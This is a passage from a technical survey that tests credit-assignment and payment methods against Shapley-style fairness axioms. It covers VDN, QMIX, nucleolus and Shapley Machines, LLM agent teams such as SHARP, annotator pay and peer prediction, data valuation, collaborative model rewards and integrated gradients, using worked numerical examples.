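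VDN (2017) uses a critic that predicts the team's value as the sum of one value per agent, Q = Σ Q_i(o_i, a_i), so the shares always add up to the predicted value. But the prediction can be wrong. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both work and nothing otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The best-fitting sum predicts 7.5 when both work, 2.5 when one does and −2.5 when neither does. The sum also doesn't determine each agent's share, since adding 5 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 5 from all of the other's leaves the total unchanged. QMIX, VDN's best-known successor, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when one agent's value rises. This fits more tasks but no longer guarantees balance.

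In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace how researchers brought the Shapley value into multi-agent learning. SQDDPG (2020) trains a network to estimate how much an agent's action adds to a subset of the others, then averages the estimates over random subsets. The average is the agent's Shapley Q-value, which replaces the critic's prediction. Shapley Counterfactual Credits (2021), which replaces absent agents' actions with zeros, made this approach more stable. SHAQ (2022) brought the Shapley value into Q-learning, where agents choose the action with the highest predicted value. Learning so many coalition values can make training unstable, and much of the later work tries to avoid this.

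### A nucleolus for StarCraft units

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, want agents to form small groups that each handle a subtask, such as attacking one enemy. One network estimates V(s, a_C), what group C can earn in state s with the actions a_C. Another gives each agent a value Q_i. The group's shortfall is the most it could earn minus its members' credit:

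e(C) = max V(s, a_C) − Σ_{i∈C} Q_i(s, a_i).

The method trains the agents' values towards R + γ Σ Q_i + λξ, where R is the current reward, γ the discount factor, Σ Q_i the value of the next state, λ a weight that changes during training, and ξ the largest shortfall.

Because the method tries to minimize only the largest shortfall, it can at best find a least-core division, not the nucleolus. Such a division may give interchangeable agents different rewards, as it did when two harmful contributors received 5 and −25.

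The formulas also appear to have the wrong sign. To discourage shortfalls, an algorithm would subtract λξ and raise λ while any group gets too little. The printed version adds λξ and lowers λ in proportion to ξ, so the term fades when a group gets too little. This may be a misprint, but an algorithm that followed it would gradually move back towards ordinary value decomposition.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The approximate final win rates, in percent, were:

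| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 100 | 85 | 80 | just under 100 | 45 |
| 2c vs 64zg | 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s vs 5z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | at most 60 |
| 5m vs 6m | 100 | at most 40 | 100 | at most 40 | 70 |
| 8m vs 9m | 80 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Corridor (hardest) | over 90 | 80 | at most 20 | at most 20 | at most 20 |

In a second test, eight predators chased four prey. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX ended up catching the prey in the fewest turns, about 25.

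The new method did at least as well as the others on every StarCraft map, but the other methods' results don't track how well they fit the axioms. VDN ignores what groups could earn, yet it came second on the last two maps, while SHAQ, which builds on the Shapley value, did worst or tied for worst on four of the six. Li and colleagues didn't test a version without the shortfall term, so the gain could also come from the extra network or the learned weights. On the Corridor map, six units trained with the new method split into three pairs, one of which drew most of the enemy fire while the others attacked. Units trained with VDN might do the same, but the paper doesn't compare them.

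### A salary and a bonus

In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) liken their rule, HIS, to a salary with a performance bonus. It splits half the team reward equally and the other half by the Shapley value, so the planner (A), the coder and the tester (C) would get 38.3, 28.3 and 23.3. The equal share keeps an agent learning when the estimate of its contribution is poor, but it violates the null-contributor axiom, because a fourth agent that only repeated the others' work would still get 11.25.

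HIS does not always give a division in the core of a convex game, although the paper states that it does. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 alone, agent 2 earns nothing alone, and together they earn 1. This game is convex and its Shapley shares are 1 and 0, but HIS gives 0.75 and 0.25, so agent 1 gets less than it could earn alone. The proof gives each member of a smaller group an equal share of half that group's own value, whereas HIS gives each member an equal share of half the full team's value, which can be less.

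The algorithm doesn't use the half-and-half formula either. It updates agent i by adding two gradients,

∇_θ Q(s, a) + ∇_θ BC(log π_i(a_i | s)) × φ_i,

along with a term that encourages exploration. The first gradient uses the whole team value, with agent i's action drawn from its current policy. The second uses recorded actions and an estimate of the Shapley value, φ_i, from a few random subsets. BC is the Box–Cox transformation, which brings the log-probabilities closer to a normal distribution without changing their order.

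To estimate φ_i, the algorithm masks the actions of absent agents and uses the critic's prediction. But the critic is trained only on complete teams, so its predictions for smaller teams are extrapolations.

The Shapley value can reward an agent for a change that hurts the team, and adding the whole team value to it reduces this problem without removing it. When the planner in the two-agent example began writing its own code, the team reward fell from 10 to 8, but the planner's Shapley value rose from 5 to 7. Under half-and-half, its share would rise from 5 to 5.5. The sum of the team value and the planner's Shapley value stays at 15. But if the planner's own code earned 7 alone instead of 6, that sum would rise to 15.5, and the algorithm would still reinforce the change.

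Ding and colleagues report that their method performed best on all 21 tasks they tried. In three tasks, agents moved particles in a plane; in nine, two robot hands manipulated objects; and in the other nine, agents controlled the joints of a simulated robot. Most of the baselines, including HASAC, HAPPO and MAPPO, give every agent the same reward. FACMAC, which learns a decomposition like QMIX's, was a baseline on six of the joint-control tasks.

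The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, are more informative. On three tasks, performance dropped when the team value replaced the Shapley estimate in the second gradient, and also when the algorithm used only Shapley credit. So individual credit helped, but only as a supplement to the shared reward. Removing the Box–Cox transformation, which plays no part in dividing the reward, also cut the average return on all three tasks. When the second gradient used newly sampled actions instead of recorded ones, the agents failed to learn.

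### Shapley Machines

A developer may control only some members of a team, such as a coder that has to work with planners and testers from other companies. Wang and colleagues study this setting and try to obtain the Shapley value without estimating coalition values. Their Shapley Machine trains one value V_i per agent and builds three axioms into that training (balance, symmetry and linearity, which is a stronger form of additivity).

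The derivation starts from the proof of Shapley's theorem, which breaks a game into one joint gain per subset. The paper rescales these pieces so that each, taken alone, would pay the full team the same amount, its total value v(s). It then lists the subsets from smallest to largest and represents the n-th piece by the n-step return,

R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}R_{t+n−1} + γ^n v(s_{t+n}),

which adds the next n rewards to the predicted value of the state that follows. If the predictions are right, every n-step return has the same average, v(s), so the two lists agree. But they agree only because every entry is the value of the full team. The algorithm never finds out what a smaller team would earn.

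The weights on the pieces could have carried that information. The paper sets them in advance instead, to (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, with λ^{m−1} for the last of the m subsets. With three agents and λ = 0.85, they compare with the planner's team as follows:

| Subset | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gain as a fraction of 90 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
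| Preset weight | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

If the preset weights described a real game, its Shapley value would divide the 90 into 32.5, 29.9 and 27.6 whatever the agents did. A would get the most only because it comes first in the list. The weights are also always positive. Wang and colleagues argue that positive weights are enough because cooperation never lowers a group's total in the games they consider. The planner's team is a counterexample, since merging separate groups always raises the team's total, yet the three-way term is negative.

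The preset weights produce truncated TD(λ), a standard way to train a critic by averaging n-step returns of different lengths. Linearity is compatible with this method, but so are many other division rules.

According to the paper's main theorem, the learned values are Shapley values. The argument is that training enforces the axioms and only the Shapley value satisfies them, but this argument has two gaps.

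An equal split satisfies balance, symmetry and linearity, so the null-contributor axiom is needed to rule it out. Wang and colleagues hold that the breakdown into subsets already contains this axiom, but no part of the training gives a zero share to an agent that contributes nothing.

Second, the training doesn't determine the shares. For balance, the method replaces agent i's reward with

R_t − α Σ_{j≠i} [V_j(s_t) − γV_j(s_{t+1})],

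the team reward minus the part that the other agents' values account for. With α = 1, every division that adds up to the team's value satisfies the resulting equations, including one that gives everything to a single agent. In practice, the paper sets α to 0.01 to keep training stable, so each agent receives nearly the whole team reward. An extra loss pulls the sum of the values towards the team's return, but with a weight of at most 0.01, against 0.5 for the ordinary critic loss. In a one-step version of the planner's task, ignoring the paper's rescaling of rewards, each agent's value would settle at 85. The three would sum to 255, not 90.

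Shapley proved in 1953 that any rule satisfying all of his axioms in every game is the Shapley value, but his theorem doesn't show that these networks learn such a rule.

The Banzhaf Machine leaves out the balance terms and gives every agent the full team reward. Wang and colleagues say that its values align with the Banzhaf index, but symmetry and linearity hold for every semivalue, so these two axioms don't distinguish the Banzhaf index from other semivalues.

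The experiments used one pursuit game with three pursuers and four StarCraft maps with three to ten units. Agents from five earlier training methods served as the teammates outside the developer's control. The two base algorithms were IPPO, which trains each agent separately, and POAM, which also learns to predict teammates' behaviour. In every scenario, the best variant of each base algorithm was a Shapley or Banzhaf Machine, though on the two largest maps the Banzhaf Machine was the same as the base algorithm. The Shapley Machine usually performed best, sometimes by a small margin. With ten units and IPPO, it became unstable and performed worse than the base algorithm, probably because errors in the other agents' values accumulate in the modified reward.

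### Teams of language models

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives language-model agents prompts for bargaining over rewards. Before acting, an agent judges whether its plan helps or harms the others, then asks for or offers a transfer of reward. After the task, it estimates its contribution and negotiates again. In the paper's simplest example, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that another can escape and earn 10. The pair gains 9 in total, and a transfer of 5.5 to the agent that pulled the lever leaves each with 4.5, its Shapley value.

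For longer tasks, the paper's formula replaces the marginal contribution to each subset with the marginal contribution to the full team. Every term then contains the same number, and the weights sum to one, so the formula gives each agent's leave-one-out contribution. In the lever example, each agent would ask for 9, and the bargaining would have to reconcile claims totaling 18 with a reward of 9. The final payments still balance because agents only transfer reward to one another. Hua and colleagues report better cooperation in the lever game, a multi-step battle game and a simulated software company. These experiments test bargaining through prompts and don't train the models.

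*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* does propose a training signal, but it leaves experiments for later. After a successful run, it computes each agent's Shapley value, φ_i, and divides that among the agent's k messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it pushes in the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushes against it and 0 if it does neither. A message with label s receives

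φ_i × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)],

where s̄ is the agent's average label and λ sets how much the labels matter. If the coder's share is 26.7 and its three messages have labels +1, 0 and −1, then with λ = 0.25 they get 15.6, 8.9 and 2.2. For an agent with a negative share, the messages that fit its harmful direction get the largest penalty.

These amounts always add up to φ_i for each agent. The amounts for all agents add up to the team reward only if a team made up entirely of default agents earns nothing. The paper's claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit is true of leave-one-out credit but not of the Shapley value, which gave two interchangeable coders 45 each.

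After a failed run, the proposed method searches for the first harmful message and trains the agent to prefer a better one. A binary search takes about six checks for 64 messages, but it assumes that a run stays off track after its first error. This conflicts with the paper's aim of rewarding agents that repair errors. If message 3 contains an error, message 5 fixes it and message 8 ruins the run again, the search can return message 8 instead of message 3.

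SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, has been used in actual training. One language model plays all the roles: a planner that breaks a question into subtasks, and workers that search the web or run code. A worker's credit is its leave-one-out contribution to the team's result, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero. Each agent's total reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

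In one example, the team must say what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With the search worker, the team correctly answers 92%. With that worker's reply masked, the planner guesses 85%, so the worker's credit is 1. In another example, the team must say which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reports that no formal parties existed yet, and the team's answer counts as wrong. Without the worker, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican", which counts as right. The paper therefore classifies the worker as harmful even though its report was accurate, because the error is in the team reward itself, which no division rule can correct.

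Like other leave-one-out contributions, worker credits don't have to add up to the total reward. After training, 13% of worker calls had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the remaining 83% or so had none.

The last step changes the credit further. For each question, SHARP samples eight runs, subtracts each agent's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four runs succeed and, ignoring the tool score, consider three workers:

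| Worker | Credit in successful runs | Advantage in successful runs | Advantage in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never matters | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Always essential | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Essential in two of four | 1 or 0 | +1.5 or +0.3 | −0.9 |

The first worker is a null contributor, yet it gets the same signal as the second. Credit affects learning only when it varies across an agent's own runs, as in the third row, so the relative size of the agents' shares hardly matters. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since training needs to compare an agent's actions with one another.

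With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, the best method that gives all agents the same reward, averaged 30.8%. The improvements of 23.66% and 14.05% in the paper's abstract are relative to the average score of several weaker and stronger baselines, not percentage points over the best one.

### Which axioms do the methods meet?

In the table below, "approximate" means the axiom would hold if the method's estimates were accurate, and "not met" means it can fail even with accurate estimates. Monotonicity is performance monotonicity applied to single actions, and group rationality means choosing a core division whenever one exists.

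| Method | Balance | Symmetry | Null contributor | Monotonicity | Group rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | not met | approximate | approximate | approximate | not met |
| VDN | approximate | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| Shapley Q-values (SQDDPG) | approximate | approximate | approximate | not met | not met |
| Nucleolus credit, with corrected signs | approximate | not met | approximate | not met | approximate |
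| HIS | not met | approximate | not met | not met | not met |
| Shapley Machine | not met | approximate | not met | approximate | not met |
| Banzhaf Machine | not met | exact | not met | exact | not met |
| Shapley-Coop | exact | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* | exact | exact | exact | not met | not met |
| SHARP, worker credit alone | not met | approximate | approximate | approximate | not met |
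| SHARP, total reward | not met | approximate | not met | approximate | not met |

The entries for *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* assume that the run succeeds, that every subset of agents gets a separate rerun, and that an empty team earns nothing. If only a sample of subsets were rerun, symmetry would hold only approximately. The entries for SHARP describe the rewards before normalisation, and monotonicity also requires that the run without a worker does not depend on what that worker did.

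No method satisfies balance, the null-contributor axiom and monotonicity together, as we would expect from the 2021 impossibility result. The methods that beat strong baselines in training violate different axioms. HIS and SHARP both add the full team reward to individual credit, which violates balance and the null-contributor axiom. HIS did worse without that addition.

### Do the gains come from the axioms?

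To show that an axiom causes a gain, an experiment has to drop that axiom and keep everything else the same. The closest experiment compares the Shapley Machine with the Banzhaf Machine, which differ in the balance terms. With POAM, the Shapley Machine did better on most maps when the teammates came from new training runs of familiar methods. When the teammates came from methods absent from training, the Banzhaf Machine was as good or better in most cases. The balance terms therefore help in some settings and hurt in others. Because they change each reward so little and leave the total far from balanced, the comparison is more a test of a small adjustment to the reward than of balance.

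Wang and colleagues also attribute the Banzhaf Machine's lead over its base algorithms to linearity. The machine changes only how many n-step returns the critic averages, setting this to the number of subsets. On the five-unit map, that number is 31, while the base algorithm averages over up to 70 steps. But in the paper's tests, learning was almost identical with 31 and 70 at λ = 0.85, since the weights beyond the 31st are close to zero. Changing λ from 0.85 to 0.5 made a large difference on another task. We would expect these results if the benefit came from the usual trade-off in TD(λ), where longer returns are noisier and shorter ones are more affected by the critic's errors. Both machines' critic losses also fell faster than the base algorithms', which suggests that the benefit came from easier prediction rather than fairer shares.

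SHARP's ablation varies who gets individual credit. On 200 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions take several steps to answer, accuracy was:

| Individual credit for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| The planner only | 47.60% |
| The workers only | 48.00% |
| Both | 50.76% |

The first two gains amount to one or two questions, and the last to seven or eight, so chance could explain much of the pattern. The paper also varied the fraction of worker calls that received credit. Crediting all calls instead of none raised accuracy from 47.00% to 50.76% and cut the tokens used per question from about 9,100 to 8,300, but it increased the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. More feedback about individual workers seems to help, but these tests don't compare division rules, so a full Shapley estimate or a judge's rating of each worker might have done as well as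 leave-one-out credit.

HIS comes closer with its shared-reward variant, which keeps the second gradient and replaces only the credit inside it. Performance dropped, which shows that individual credit carried useful information. But Ding and colleagues didn't try leave-one-out credit or the Banzhaf index in the same place, so the result doesn't show that the credit had to satisfy Shapley's axioms.

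None of these studies drops symmetry or the null-contributor axiom alone. A direct test would rerun the same subsets of a team and compute Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out credit from the same results. It would then rescale all three to the same spread and train a separate copy of the team on each. The team would need at least three agents, because with two the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are identical.

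## How do the axioms apply to annotators and data owners?

Annotators usually know their pay before anyone knows what their labels are worth. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid doctors 20 taka for each answer they wrote and 5 taka for each rating. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid by the hour instead, because some pairs of peer reviews took much longer to compare than others. *MRMR* (2025), a test of document search, paid $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality.

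Annotators' pay varies widely. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that, for roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that workers earned an average of $58.76 a month for about 12 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour.

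It is harder to establish what researchers pay annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology and found that the papers often don't report pay.

### Pay per task and pay per hour

Under pay per task, an annotator who completes q_i tasks at a price p receives p × q_i, whatever the others do. Equal numbers of tasks earn equal pay. As under the proportional claims rule, nobody gains by splitting their tasks over several accounts or by merging accounts, but a fixed price does not satisfy balance. At 0.02 per label, the 900 labels that earned 30 in the label-supply example would cost the developer 18. If the annotators supplied 2,500 labels, the developer would pay out the entire reward of 50.

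Pay per task violates the null-contributor axiom, because annotators receive full pay even for useless labels. It also rewards haste. The doctors earned 400–600 taka an hour writing answers, which implies two to three minutes per answer. A doctor who spent six minutes on a better answer would earn only 200 taka an hour. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but an annotator who learns to do the same work faster earns less for it.

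Workers may also spend time they aren't paid for. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which about 34% of workers' time on a platform was unpaid.

The symmetry axiom gives annotators little protection, because it applies only within one division problem. A firm can still offer less for similar work on its next project. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor, which hires annotators, offered workers from a project paying $21 an hour a place on a very similar one paying $16.

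### What is one training example worth?

Data valuation aims to measure what each contributor's data adds to a model. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, treats every training example as a contributor. The value of a subset is the test accuracy of a model trained on it. The method estimates Shapley values by permutation sampling. It adds examples in random order, retrains the model after each addition, and stops early once accuracy is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset. Without early stopping, one order of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 training runs, or almost 17 hours at one minute per run.

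Training is also partly random, so the same data can give different accuracies. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed Data Banzhaf in 2023 because, among semivalues, the Banzhaf index tolerates the largest errors in the coalition values before two examples can swap ranks. It also takes less computation to estimate. The method trains models on random subsets and compares the average accuracy of those that contain an example with the average of those that don't, so every training run helps to value every example. Banzhaf values lack balance, which matters little for finding bad data but makes them awkward as payments.

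More recent methods avoid retraining. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Jia and colleagues published in 2024, values examples during a single training run. At each step, example i's credit is approximately

η × ∇ℓ(z_i) · ∇ℓ(z_test),

where η is the step size and the two gradients are the directions in which the loss on example i and on a test example rises fastest. The credit is positive if learning from example i also reduces the test loss. In this approximation, the effects of the examples in a step simply add up, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the leave-one-out contribution are all the same. The simplest version adds little to the cost of ordinary training. However, it values an example's effect on that particular run, so two identical examples can receive different credit if the model sees them at different times.

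All these values depend on the test data, and data owners may not agree on which test data to use. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two hospitals that pool records to predict diabetes. One mainly wants accurate predictions for women and the other for young patients, so they would value the same records differently.

### Correcting a label and confirming one

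Suppose a developer has 100 images with machine-made labels, 10 of which are wrong, and each correction adds 1 to the reward. Two annotators check 50 images each without making a mistake. Nine of the errors happen to be in one annotator's batch and one in the other's. Their marginal contributions are 9 and 1, because confirming a correct label doesn't change the training data. Symmetry doesn't require paying them equally, because it compares their effects on the reward, not their effort.

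If the developer assigned the images at random, the difference in errors found is luck. Each annotator could expect to correct five errors, so paying 0.1 per check gives each of them 5 and still adds up to 10. This fits Moulin and Sprumont's partial-responsibility view, under which equal quantities earn equal amounts. But if the annotators chose their own images, the one who found nine errors may have been better at spotting suspicious labels, so the case for paying 9 and 1 is stronger.

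Paying only for corrections would also tempt annotators to change labels that were right. But under a flat rate, an annotator who approves all 50 labels without looking earns as much as one who checks them. To catch this, the developer can mix in some images whose labels it already knows, but someone has to establish those labels first.

### Paying for agreement

When nobody knows the true label, peer prediction pays annotators by comparing their reports. Majority voting is a crude version of this. For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), annotators judged how similar two news articles were and received $0.26 for each accepted answer. They received $0.15 for an answer that the majority check rejected, provided they had left a valid comment. An annotator who was right when the majority was wrong therefore earned at least $0.11 less.

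Paying for agreement alone has a further problem, since annotators can agree every time by always giving the same answer. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, which is to subtract the agreement that would occur on unrelated tasks. Suppose two annotators label photographs, half of which show a cat, and each is right 80% of the time if they look. They earn 1 point if their labels for the same photograph match and lose 1 point if their labels for two different photographs match:

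| Behaviour | Match on the same photograph | Match on different photographs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One looks, the other always answers "cat" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always answer "cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answer "cat" if the file number is even | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Annotators no longer gain by always answering "cat", but they can still do better than they would by working honestly if they agree on a rule that has nothing to do with cats, such as one based on file numbers. The developer can make this harder by pairing annotators at random and hiding the file numbers.

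Peer prediction violates the balance axiom because its payments depend on agreement between annotators instead of the model's performance. It also violates the null-contributor axiom, because it needs two people to label the same photograph and pays both even if the second label doesn't improve the model.

Equally good annotators can also earn different amounts. Two annotators who are right with probabilities p and q each earn 2(p − ½)(q − ½) on average. Someone who is right 80% of the time earns 0.18 with an equally good partner but only 0.06 with one who is right 60% of the time. Performance monotonicity holds on average, since greater accuracy raises expected pay whenever the partner does better than chance. It can fail on a single photograph, where an annotator who labels correctly loses the point if the partner is wrong.

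### When the reward can be copied

Data owners can receive the trained model as their reward. Giving one owner a copy doesn't leave less for the others, so the shares don't need to sum to the model's value. Even the redundant pair, who earn 10 each alone but only 12 together, can both do better than alone if each receives the model worth 12.

Sim and colleagues replace balance with two weaker conditions. Nobody may receive a better model than the one trained on all the data, and at least one owner must receive that model. They keep individual rationality, symmetry and the null-contributor axiom and add two more fairness axioms:

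- *Strict desirability:* if owner i adds at least as much as owner j to every group, and more to some group, i must receive a better model than j.
- *Strict monotonicity:* if i's data become more valuable to some group and nothing else changes, i must receive a better model than before, unless it already had the best one available.

Their rule gives owner i a model worth

r_i = (φ_i/φ*)^ρ × v(N),

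where φ_i is i's Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two owners' data are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so with ρ = 1 they receive models worth 8 and 4.8. The smaller owner would then do better alone. Lowering ρ to 0.92 raises its model to 5, and ρ = 0 gives both owners the full model, but then better data earn nothing extra.

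The operator produces the weaker model by adding noise to the other owner's data before training. The operator could give everyone the best model at no extra cost, so the only reason to give anyone a weaker one is to encourage owners to collect good data. If the owners are hospitals, the weaker predictions may harm patients.

Sim and colleagues measure value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, so the parties don't need a shared test set. But in the regression models they tested, this measure depends on the inputs and the assumed noise level, not on the labels. Careless labels can therefore score as well as careful ones, so the method relies on the paper's assumption that all parties are honest. More information also didn't guarantee better predictions. On the diabetes and housing data, owners' predictions got worse about 15% of the time.

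*Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (2021) gives owners artificial data instead of a finished model, so they can train whatever model they need.

### Ratios and reciprocity

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* keeps the same scaling but measures each contribution as a percentage improvement, v(S ∪ {i})/v(S) − 1, and counts the contribution of an owner who joins an empty group as zero. In the two-owner example, the larger owner improves the other's model by 60%, and the smaller one improves the other's by 14%. Averaging over both joining orders gives them values of 0.3 and 0.071, so with ρ = 1 they receive models worth 8 and 1.9.

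The paper recommends ratios as fairer to small contributors and reports that they did better in a test with seven agents, but the printed formula gives the opposite result. The best model in that test is worth 5.29, and with ρ = 1 the smallest agent gets about 0.68 under the ratio rule and 1.16 under the ordinary Shapley rule. With two owners, the ratio rule always gives the smaller owner a worse model than the Shapley rule does, because it ignores what that owner can do alone.

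The formula is also undefined if two owners have identical data. Neither owner's data improves the other's model, so both values are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The paper's wider point still holds where the formula is defined: without balance, the fairness axioms no longer uniquely determine the Shapley value.

*A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* restores uniqueness with an axiom called balanced reciprocity. It requires any two owners to gain equally from each other's participation. If M_i(C) is the value of the model that owner i receives in group C, then

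M_i(C) − M_i(C without j) = M_j(C) − M_j(C without i).

This requirement is the balanced contributions axiom applied to copies. The paper replaces balance with two other requirements, that someone in each group gets the group's best model and that owners outside the group get what they can achieve alone. Only one rule satisfies all three.

| Rule | Larger owner | Smaller owner |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7 | 5 |
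| Scaled Shapley, ρ = 1 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Scaled Shapley, ρ = 0.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Ratio-based, ρ = 1 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Balanced reciprocity | 8 | 6 |

Under balanced reciprocity, both owners gain 1. The rule works from smaller groups to larger ones in the same way. If three owners' data are worth 1, 2 and 3 and their values add up, the owners receive models worth 3, 5 and 6, compared with 2, 4 and 6 under the scaled Shapley rule.

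The equal-gains rule can also make two owners lose equally from each other's participation. In one of the paper's examples, owner 2 receives a model worth 7 in a group with owners 3 and 4. When owner 1 joins, the best model is still worth 9, but owner 2's model drops to 5. Owner 1 also gets 7 without owner 2 and 5 with it. Each makes the other easier to replace, so the rule cuts both rewards, even though the operator could keep giving them the better models at no extra cost.

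This rule also satisfies only a weaker form of monotonicity. If the model that owners 1 and 3 can produce together rises in value from 4 to 5, both get better models when they work as a pair. But in the full group of four, their rewards stay the same and owner 2's falls from 5 to 4.

### Paying for value that appears later

Some contributions prove useful long after the work is done. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger that links people's labels, prompts and complaints to the changes they led to and to tests that developers can rerun on later versions. For example, participants might notice that a system's street designs leave out wheelchair-accessible paths. The developer turns this complaint into a test, and the participants earn credit whenever the test catches the fault again. They can also earn credit when a scheduled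 evaluation uses their test, even if it finds no fault.

Each organisation would decide what a credit is worth, so its contracts would determine which axioms the payments satisfy. If an organisation paid a full credit for every test that caught a fault, people could gain by submitting near-copies of the same test. Mushkani suggests caps, quality checks and audits to limit this, but reports no long-term use of the ledger. Only one of the four urban-planning projects in the paper reported its terms of payment.

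Paying for data can also change what people buy. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform whose customers choose between the work of two creators and the output of an AI trained on that work. Suppose the creators' quality is 0.7 and 0.4, their participation costs are moderate, and the platform gives them 30% of the revenue from their own sales. If the platform pays nothing for training data, the weaker creator will leave unless her work sells, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough that about 5% of customers buy hers. If the platform also shares 30% of its AI revenue, she stays even without sales. The platform then raises the price, and customers stop buying her work.

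In this example, the two creators together receive 0.153 from the AI revenue. An equal split gives each 0.076, while weighting by quality gives the stronger creator 0.097 and the weaker one 0.056. Prices, sales and the platform's profit are the same under both rules, because the platform pays out 30% either way and both creators still have reason to stay.

At these prices, the AI earns nothing unless it has both creators' data, so the Shapley value divides the AI revenue equally rather than by quality. Quality weights also leave out how each creator's work makes the AI easier to steer towards her style. If the weaker creator's work adds little to the AI's quality, quality-weighted pay may not cover her costs, and the platform could lose data that its AI depends on.

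## How do the axioms apply to parts of a model?

A model's parts include its input features, the neurons and attention heads inside the network, and the words it generates. An agent built on a language model also has modules for jobs such as planning. None of these parts has interests of its own or can earn anything elsewhere. Individual rationality and the core therefore lose their usual purpose, and consistency only makes calculation easier. The shares should be judged by whether they explain the model correctly or help to train it.

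### Integrated gradients

To explain an output, we can divide the difference between the network's output F for the actual input x and its output for a baseline x′, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose integrated gradients, which gives feature i

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

When the baseline is zero, this is the Aumann-Shapley formula with a network in place of the production function. For any baseline, the features move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values.

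Suppose F = x₁²x₂, the baseline is zero and the input is (3, 2), so the output is 18. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the two gradients are 12t² and 9t², which average 4 and 3 over the line. Multiplying these averages by 3 and 2 gives shares of 12 and 6. The Shapley value gives each feature 9, because neither feature affects the output while the other is zero.

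Sundararajan and colleagues took most of their axioms from cost sharing. Balance appears as "completeness", the null-contributor axiom as "sensitivity(b)", and additivity as "linearity", which also covers multiples of a function. Symmetry requires equal shares for interchangeable features with the same values and baselines. They add two axioms for networks:

- *Sensitivity(a):* if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero share.
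- *Implementation invariance:* two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same shares.

The ordinary gradient violates sensitivity(a). Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of x = 0, gives x a share of 1.

Integrated gradients also has a weakness of Aumann-Shapley pricing. A feature can lose its whole share when its value increases, as the label firm did when it supplied more labels than there were images. This is a poor way to pay a supplier, but it is reasonable in an explanation because the other feature then limits the output.

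### The disputed uniqueness claims

A path method credits features along some route from the baseline to the input, not necessarily a straight one. The 2017 paper wrongly claimed that only path methods satisfy balance, linearity, the null-contributor axiom and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only symmetric path method.

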